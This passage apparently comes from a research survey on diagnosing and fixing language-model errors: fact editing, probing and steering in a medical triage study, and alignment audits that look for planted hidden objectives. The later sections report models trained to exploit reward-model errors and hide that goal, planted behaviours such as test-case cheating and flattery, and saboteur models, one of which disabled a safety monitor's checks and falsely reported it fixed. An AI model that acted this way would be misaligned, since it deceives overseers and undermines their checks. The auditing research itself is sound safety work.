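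Newer results suggest that the relationship depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across groups of layers, tracing strength and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Like Meng and colleagues' original comparison, these results compare layers, so they don't show that tracing can choose the right layer for a particular fact. In Dream, three localisation methods agreed closely but missed some of the layers where edits worked. Even when diagnostic methods agree on a location, a repair may therefore also work elsewhere.

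The layer that causal tracing identifies for a fact may also change with the fact's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Space Needle's location at layer 18 for one phrasing and layer 14 for another. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These few examples are not a systematic measurement, but they pose a problem for any method that edits one layer. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as *Moir* (2026) does in six models.

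### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers, a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh the rest. Suppose the middle layers together add 5 to the model's score for "Seattle". An edit in another layer that adds 12 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, although the middle layers still add 5 for "Seattle". The model will answer "Seattle" again if a differently worded question fails to trigger the edited layer.

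In this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. Hase and colleagues left this as a hypothesis and noted that it would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones and swapping layers arbitrarily damages a model badly.

They also argue that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but editing requires knowing which weights to change to alter the answer. An accurate trace may therefore be a poor guide to which weights to edit.

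### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers have often used editing to check whether they have correctly localised a behaviour. They change the component that seems responsible and count the expected change in behaviour as support. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model whose attention layers are made up of 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then steered the model by changing those activations.

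Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 random sets of the same size, using the earlier method's steering. The chosen heads did far better, partly because the steering used the same activations that had been used to select them. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each set. With those edits, random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as edits trained across all the attention layers.

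They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked about as well as training all the attention layers, though none of the five heads had stood out in the probes. If editing any of several places can control a behaviour, a successful edit at one does not show that the behaviour originates there. The study covers only one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Still, the results show a weakness in the usual control, which compares a tailored edit at the suspected site with a crude edit elsewhere. Any difference may come from the quality of the edits rather than their location.

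*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questioned what these edits change. Damai Dai and colleagues had proposed that a fact is stored in two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs. Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar and found equally small sets of neurons. In the language model BERT, one neuron was associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Silencing the second neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general and of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together.

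Editing the neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. The probabilities alone would have shown a clear causal effect, even though the edits would have been almost useless for correcting the model's answers.

ROME changes answers much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that the change is narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits work in only one direction. The synonym failures are harder to reconcile with the idea that ROME rewrites a stored fact rather than an association between particular words.

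### Edited models in realistic use

Most early tests of model editing were lenient. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly and used six editing methods to correct the answers one at a time. After editing, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with the roughly 96% typical of earlier evaluations. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, compared with 95.5% and 92.9% on the same questions under the older style of test.

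The older tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the response at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b stop on its own, ROME's accuracy in one comparison fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. Edited models often began with the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

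A developer would also need to make many corrections over time. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME's accuracy on the edited questions was 0.1% in each of three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. ROME also preserved at most 2.8% of unrelated answers. One reason may be that, according to ROME's formula, each edit slightly disturbs other keys, and these disturbances can add up.

Damage to general abilities can appear suddenly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3 in 20 rounds. Both the edits and the model's general language skills held up in the early rounds, so a check after 500 edits would have given little warning. Both declined rapidly after the tenth round and then almost entirely collapsed.

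Newer editors have largely overcome this problem on standard language tests. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), the scores of models edited with earlier locate-and-edit methods fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits, while a new method avoided collapse through 20,877 edits, with a noticeable decline on one task. After 10,000 edits with the method in *HiEdit* (2026), models scored about as well on most tasks as they had before editing. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports similar stability for its own editor and, to a large extent, for two other recent ones. The method in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) preserves general language understanding through 10,000 edits by making successive edits equivalent to a single batch.

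Much of this progress comes from limiting how far the weights move and how much edits interfere with one another. These limits make editing safer, but they don't show that the edited weights were the original source of an error. A model can keep its general abilities and still fail to use a corrected fact in conversation, so Yang and colleagues' stricter tests remain relevant.

### When localisation did help

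The best evidence that a diagnosis can improve a repair comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. Guo and colleagues agreed that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, since edits confined to the components it selected often did no better than updating the whole model. They argued that methods which measure only the effect on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact and put it into words. They looked instead for the earlier MLP layers that first look the fact up.

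To locate facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They fine-tuned only those layers to replace the sport with a false one. For comparison, they applied the same training to components selected by causal tracing, to randomly selected components and to the whole model. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8b.

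When they edited the model to give individual athletes a new sport and tested it with multiple-choice questions, lookup edits produced the new answer more often than edits at other locations, by more than 40 percentage points. They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Probes showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits. Those edits had hidden the old facts without removing them, much as Hase and colleagues had suggested, so retraining could recover them.

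This advantage did not appear when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player; most locations then worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the edits to individual athletes, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn regardless of location. Finding the lookup layers also required manual analysis, and CounterFact needed a different procedure. Still, the study compared locations of equal size under the same training method, and its results support looking for an earlier cause instead of the component with the largest effect on the output.

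Other work on unlearning is less encouraging about localisation. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. It also points out that many evaluations are circular, because they use one attribution method to define where knowledge is stored and so measure only agreement with that method. *LACUNA* avoids this by assigning certain information to specific weights before the model is trained on it, so that researchers can check a localisation against a known answer.

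Locating a fact may not be the main obstacle to editing it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With all three, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. If two facts share the same internal structure, even a correct diagnosis may not make it possible to change one without damaging the other.

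### Fact editing against the five checks

Showing that a model has a fact wrong is harder than reproducing a wrong answer to a fixed prompt, because the error should also appear across paraphrases, reversed questions and ordinary conversation. CounterFact also replaces true answers with false ones, so many of these experiments tested whether a model could be changed, without diagnosing a real error. Yang and colleagues started from real errors, but they tested repairs and did not investigate why the models had been wrong.

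Meng and colleagues' averages over layers did not rule out the main alternative to their explanation, which was that edits at many layers could produce the same answer whether or not those layers stored the fact. Hase and colleagues' comparison of individual facts strongly supports this alternative.

Causal tracing meets one part of the causal test, since restoring an activation brings back the right answer. ROME changes the answer by editing the weights, which seems to meet the rest of the test, but the control fails because comparable edits at other layers also work. A fix can therefore succeed even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. A fairer control would give the rival locations equally well-designed edits and compare how thoroughly each removes the old behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did.

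None of these methods traces a fact to its origin in the training data. A model may be wrong because its sources were wrong, were out of date, or hardly mentioned the subject, and an edit looks the same in all three cases.

ROME prevents recurrence well when a prompt is a simple paraphrase, but poorly when it uses synonyms or reverses the statement. The check also covers damage to other abilities, which the newer editors reduce. Guo and colleagues' retraining test is the strictest because it can reveal an old fact that no longer appears in the model's answers. Even their best edits left about a fifth of the facts recoverable.

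## Emergencies missed by a medical triage model

A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the information needed for the right one. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether finding that information helps correct the error, using medical emergencies that two language models had failed to flag.

The study used 400 patient cases. A physician wrote half as short vignettes, and the other half were anonymised messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled 256 cases as benign and 144 as hazards, which ranged from anaphylaxis to drug interactions and privacy problems.

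Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct each have roughly 8 billion weights. Steerling passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Qwen is an ordinary chat model. Each model wrote free-text advice, and a script counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By this measure, Steerling detected 35% of the hazards and Qwen 45%. Qwen also raised false alarms in 40 of the benign cases.

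### What the probe found

Basu and colleagues trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers to predict the physicians' labels from that layer's activations, averaged over the text. On cases left out of training, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of hazards caught against the share of benign cases wrongly flagged at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

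Basu and colleagues reported a 53-point gap between knowledge and action by subtracting the share of hazards Qwen detected (45%) from the probe's AUROC (98%). These figures measure different things, so accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and Qwen 70%.

The way the cases were collected also helped the probe. Of the 200 vignettes written by the physician, 132 were hazards, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. Suppose a probe recognised nothing except which source a text came from, and labelled every vignette a hazard:

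true-positive rate = 132/144 = 0.917

false-positive rate = 68/256 = 0.266

AUROC = (0.917 + 1 − 0.266) / 2 = 0.83

The last formula holds for any classifier that gives only two scores. Such a probe would look good without detecting any danger.

Source alone can't explain the 98.2% AUROC, however. About 30% of all hazard–benign pairs come from the same source, and on those a source detector would do no better than chance. The actual probe misordered about 1.8% of all pairs. Even if all those errors were in same-source pairs, it ordered about 94% of such pairs correctly. Most same-source pairs are pairs of vignettes, though, and for the real messages alone the same calculation gives a minimum AUROC of only about 0.70. Basu and colleagues don't report separate results for each source in the main text or the appendix.

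The probe scored 0.96 at the earliest layer listed in the appendix. Averaged activations that early in a network mostly reflect which words a text contains, so the probe may have relied on vocabulary such as drug names. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words would test this. The triage study does not include this comparison, but *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does for mistakes in written reasoning, where its probe scored 0.787 and the text-only classifier scored 0.590.

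### Four ways of intervening

Basu and colleagues then tried to use this information to improve the advice. The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the physician's vignettes.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
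| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: 20 SAE features held at chosen values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patching at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: steering vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen: steering vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

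Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling did no better than changing random ones. Oddly, the best of the fixed settings suppressed the hazard concepts instead of strengthening them. Some of the changes in Steerling's answers may be due to chance. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and Basu and colleagues mention switching it off only for the patching and steering-vector experiments. After the random change, Steerling detected 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, which is roughly what we would expect if its new answers didn't depend on its earlier ones. A second run with no intervention would have shown how much its answers vary by chance.

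The SAE result is the weakest evidence in the study. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active on each token, although an SAE is meant to use only a few. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and changed only 20 of them, which left most of the hazard-related signal untouched. Other researchers had released SAEs for this model in 2025, trained on 500 million activations with a target of 64 active features per token, but Basu and colleagues wrote that no ready-made SAE existed.

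The lack of any change, even with random features, is also surprising, because the procedure replaced Qwen's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which usually disturbs the output. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in a quarter or more of such a reconstruction sharply degraded a radiology model's reports. Basu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's later layers compensated for the change, but the edit may also never have taken effect. They could have checked by setting a feature high enough that a working edit would garble the text.

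The patching and steering-vector methods are almost the same. Both take the average activations for detected hazards, subtract the average for missed ones, scale the result to length 1 and add a multiple of it at the last token. The main difference is that they do this at different, adjacent layers. At strength 5, the steering vector had a net gain of 10 detections, while a random vector had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10, the strength at which the steering vector did best.

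### Emergencies the script missed

Qwen often gave urgent advice in the third person, such as telling the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and the script didn't recognise it. A refined script raised Qwen's baseline from 45% to 73%, or from 65 detected hazards to 105. This gain of 40 detections compares with a net gain of 15 from the best steering.

Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty script doesn't bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because it scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But they built the steering vector from the script's labels. If about half of the supposed misses were detections in different words, the vector may partly represent phrasing, and some of the 19 corrections may have changed the wording rather than the advice.

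They had asked for free text because earlier work had shown that answer format affects triage scores. A later version of that work, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), covers eleven model configurations and six formats. It concludes that the rate of missed emergencies in an earlier study was not a stable property of the models.

### Why a model may not use what it represents

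A probe shows that information can be extracted from a model's activations, but not whether the later layers use it or, if they don't, why. Basu and colleagues therefore established that the information was available inside the model without finding where it was lost on its way to the output.

One explanation needs no access to the activations. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, re-examined cases on which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48% of emergencies. They asked several models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers therefore suspected the rule that turns a probability into advice. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should refer a patient when

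p > cost of an unnecessary referral / (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. The service reportedly runs on GPT-5-mini. When the prompt stated that missed emergencies were five or ten times worse than unnecessary referrals, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service itself, and the service's results were somewhat worse than a strict threshold alone would produce.

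By the original script's scoring, Qwen flagged 16% of benign cases and caught only 45% of hazards. A strict threshold can't fully explain these failures either, because it would have produced few false alarms. Any ranking of cases that gives these two rates at some threshold has an AUROC of at most 0.16 × 0.45 + 0.84 × 1 = 0.91, below the probe's 0.98. Basu and colleagues did not ask Qwen for probabilities, and they tried a safety-focused prompt only on Steerling.

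The information may also fade before the model answers. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three other models and 60 cases. While the models read a case, the probes identified emergencies with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the token where the models chose a multiple-choice answer, the AUROCs fell to 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53. This drop narrows down where the failures might arise, but ablating or steering features related to the answer format in one model changed at most 2 of its 60 answers. The researchers conclude only that the signal is present, not that the models use it.

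Another possibility is that the direction that reveals a problem differs from the one that controls the response. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated the real from the invented. But adding a direction that distinguished them made the model invent more answers. One detection direction was nearly perpendicular, at about 83 degrees, to the direction that produced refusals. Rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals on a harder set of invented questions from 13% to 60%. For a simple formatting choice, though, the same direction both detected and controlled the behaviour.

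Other results vary too. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a probe's direction corrected no factual errors in seven models at six strengths. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that, for deception, the best way to compute a direction for steering was not the best way to compute one for detection. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

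### Steering that corrected errors

Several 2026 studies had more success with steering, which is evidence against treating the triage results as a general limit. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering towards activations associated with correct answers improved accuracy across three models. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) used a similar direction for mathematics but applied it only to the eight attention heads with the largest estimated effect on the output. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school-level problems from 66.8% to 83.7%.

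On a harder test, the same method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from about 54% to 78%, and reversing the direction lowered it to 28%. Choosing heads by how well a probe could read correctness from them lowered accuracy to 31%, so probe performance was a poor way to choose which heads to change.

These errors clearly came from the prompts, which asked for a direct answer and, for Qwen, forbade any working. The steered models wrote out a short calculation instead. Llama scored 83.4% on the school-level problems when simply asked to reason step by step, so changing the prompt worked about as well as changing the activations.

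SAE steering has also changed clinical output. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ablated about 500 candidate features per layer one at a time, counted the resulting errors in chest X-ray reports, and then suppressed the harmful features and strengthened the helpful ones. On the main test set, their primary model omitted 654 fewer findings but added 1,112 false ones, and total significant errors rose by 635. The overall quality score still improved because its formula gives recovered findings more weight than false ones. On a second dataset, the total number of errors fell by 713. Whether such changes are an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

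### The triage study against the five checks

*Reproduction* is incomplete. Basu and colleagues sampled one baseline answer per case, so they can't distinguish hazards that Qwen always misses from those it misses occasionally. The 39 cases it still missed under the refined script would be the natural ones to rerun.

The refined script shows that one alternative explanation, a measurement error, accounts for about half of the reported misses. The study does not establish whether the probe relied on vocabulary or how much a different prompt would have improved Qwen's results.

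The steering vector provides some supporting evidence on the *causal test*, because it outperformed a random vector at strength 5. Testing the reversed vector would have shown whether it could also make Qwen miss hazards it normally catches. Dutta and colleagues did reverse theirs.

The origin of the failure is unknown. Qwen's training may have discouraged alarming advice or included few examples of triage, but none of the four methods examines training.

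The proposed repair is furthest from clinical use on the *recurrence* check. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they don't report what steering did to the 256 benign cases. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct many misses. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would leave the cause in place but could still prevent harm. The probe would first need testing on many more real messages, since the real messages in their study included only 12 hazards.

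## A hidden objective planted for auditors to find

Nobody knew why Qwen had missed emergencies in the triage study, so nobody could check whether a diagnosis was right. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise with a known answer, run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One group of researchers secretly trained a model to have a particular flaw, and four other teams tried to work out what it was. The teams had to submit a "root-cause explanation", which makes the exercise closer in form to an engineering investigation than any of the previous cases. The paper's first author, Samuel Marks, had also worked on the biography classifier.

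### Building the objective

A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, has learned to imitate human judgements. If it makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

The researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, that presented the errors as real. This taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them. The researchers then reinforced answers that exploited 47 of the errors and held out the other five.

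The five held-out errors tested whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. Adding chocolate to recipes and recommending films at the end of an answer have nothing in common except that the documents claimed reward models favour both, so a model with only separate habits would have had no reason to exploit the other five errors. The trained model exploited them, along with new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

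The model may have been acting out a description of AI systems instead of pursuing high scores, because the documents also discussed language models exploiting these errors. To help separate the two explanations, the researchers put a new preference into a news article in the prompt and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that training widened the gap between the two conditions by 11 percentage points in the Claude model. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, although the effect is modest.

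At first the model readily revealed its objective of getting high scores, so the researchers also trained it to conceal that objective. Such training generally makes a model harder to audit.

### The four teams

A strict information barrier separated the auditors from the people who had trained the model, as IEC's guidance would require. The auditors began with an open-ended investigation. They then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify all 52 behaviours.

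Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

Auditors who chatted with the model found many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked about it, the model replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of a supposedly private note for it to continue, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. These clues were useful, but the breakthrough came when teams found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the full list or ask the model for all its information on the subject.

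The best-performing team found those documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The team started with inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", rather than a strange recipe, and looked through the SAE features that these inputs activated. One feature responded most strongly to training passages about errors in reward models. Through those passages the team found the documents, which listed the behaviours that had looked unrelated. The team could then explain that the behaviours arose because the model had learned to exploit what it believed were errors in reward models.

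Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished, because the SAE seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was withholding. They later noticed that the input sentence and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so a simpler tool that only matched texts by meaning might also connect them. They tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and it found the documents equally well from the same sentence.

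The SAE had a clearer advantage when the search began with a symptom. If the query is an omelette recipe that contains chocolate, semantic search returns more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features off and on and established that they caused the model to add chocolate. This result is more relevant to root-cause analysis, since an investigation normally starts from a symptom. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this comparison, so it does not show that an auditor would have picked out the right features.

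The fourth team's failure is weak evidence about the value of training data, because the teams also differed in their access to the model and probably in skill. The scoring also favoured teams with the data, since a correct answer had to include all 52 errors, which the documents listed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams and notes that real flaws may not come with a small set of documents that explains them.

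### Repeating the game

Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced them with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

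Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agent winning the game. Even with both, a single investigation usually ended in the wrong diagnosis or none. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might win less often on an unfamiliar one.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in a replication released in December 2025. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement with training on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model also exploited errors held out of training. However, it was only slightly more likely to follow a new preference when that preference was attributed to a reward model rather than to someone else. The evidence for a general objective is therefore weaker than in the Claude model.

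Two ways of questioning the model revealed less in the Llama replication than in the original. In the original model, 1.2% of samples revealed information about reward-model errors when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when it continued a text about the assistant's behaviour. Both rates were close to zero in the Llama version.

The company Goodfire had trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. One of the SAE's features became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote, all on the list of supposed errors. The feature also responded to the documents themselves. In the ordinary model, though, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual label would hardly have pointed an auditor to reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and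 say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

### AuditBench

Results from one planted objective may not apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrated it or on synthetic documents that described it. They combined each method with weaker or stronger training against disclosing the behaviour, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

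An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each test model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The agent made ten predictions at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This task was easier than the original game because the agent had to identify what the model did but not why. Allowing ten predictions also made success easier, since an agent that always listed common chatbot faults such as flattery would sometimes be right.

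| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prewritten answer openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three techniques, each without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
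| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues a plain text outside the chat format. The helper wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without the helper, none of the three techniques improved on ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from trying a wide range of prompts. Left to itself, the agent did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

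Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on the corresponding demonstration-trained models, and lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. The agent identified one model's scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 8 when it could follow up on SAE features about regulation and AI governance. It succeeded in 15 using text completion with a helper.

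Sheshadri and colleagues examined why good evidence often failed to produce a correct answer. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other runs the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Transcripts of another model clearly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

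In terms of IEC's five steps, these investigations often established what happened but then failed at analysis or validation. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as agents improve.

The way researchers planted a behaviour also strongly affected how easy it was to find. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger kind. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even before any training against disclosure, document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for demonstration-trained models.

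Text completion did best on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6% in one group. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may well reproduce their contents when asked to continue a document. The leading tool's advantage therefore depends partly on how the flaws were introduced, and an auditor of a real model would not know whether that advantage applied.

### Three models that sabotaged openly

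AuditBench tested an agent working alone. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested a person and an agent working together, using a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. The audit also included two benign models for comparison.

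An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs without knowing how any of them had been trained. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

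Some of the evidence was obvious. In one conversation, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model disabled the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation and reported that the service was fixed. Another model referred in its written reasoning to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, the one trained on the most destructive examples. The agent had flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual conversations almost every time, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. Bowman found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour. During the audit, he did not discover that one saboteur, when given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

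The benign models also aroused suspicion. One gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear example of sabotage to support that lead. Both benign models misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated scores would have separated every saboteur from that released version. But the same comparison would also have flagged the benign models. In a real audit, investigators would not be told which models were saboteurs, so they would have to decide whether such behaviour came from a sabotage goal or from general unreliability.

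The sabotage was easier to find because it spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. All three models also committed overt acts of sabotage at least some of the time. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, since an auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Their audit tested whether investigators could detect sabotage, not whether they could trace it to its cause in training.

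### Planted and natural flaws

Planting a flaw lets researchers score a diagnosis, compare tools and count false alarms. The score is a good guide to real investigations only if planted flaws are about as easy to find as natural ones, but there is reason to think many are easier. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave an obvious trace in its activations. Natural flaws may come from many parts of a much larger training process.

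One of the researchers gave an example of such an artefact in a comment on the forum version of Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the outputs revealed information about reward-model errors. The researcher expected that the rate would have been about zero if the same documents had been part of the much larger body of text used in the model's initial training.

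In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how well tools reveal a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about 1 billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read or steer activations still varied widely in how well they revealed the quirks.

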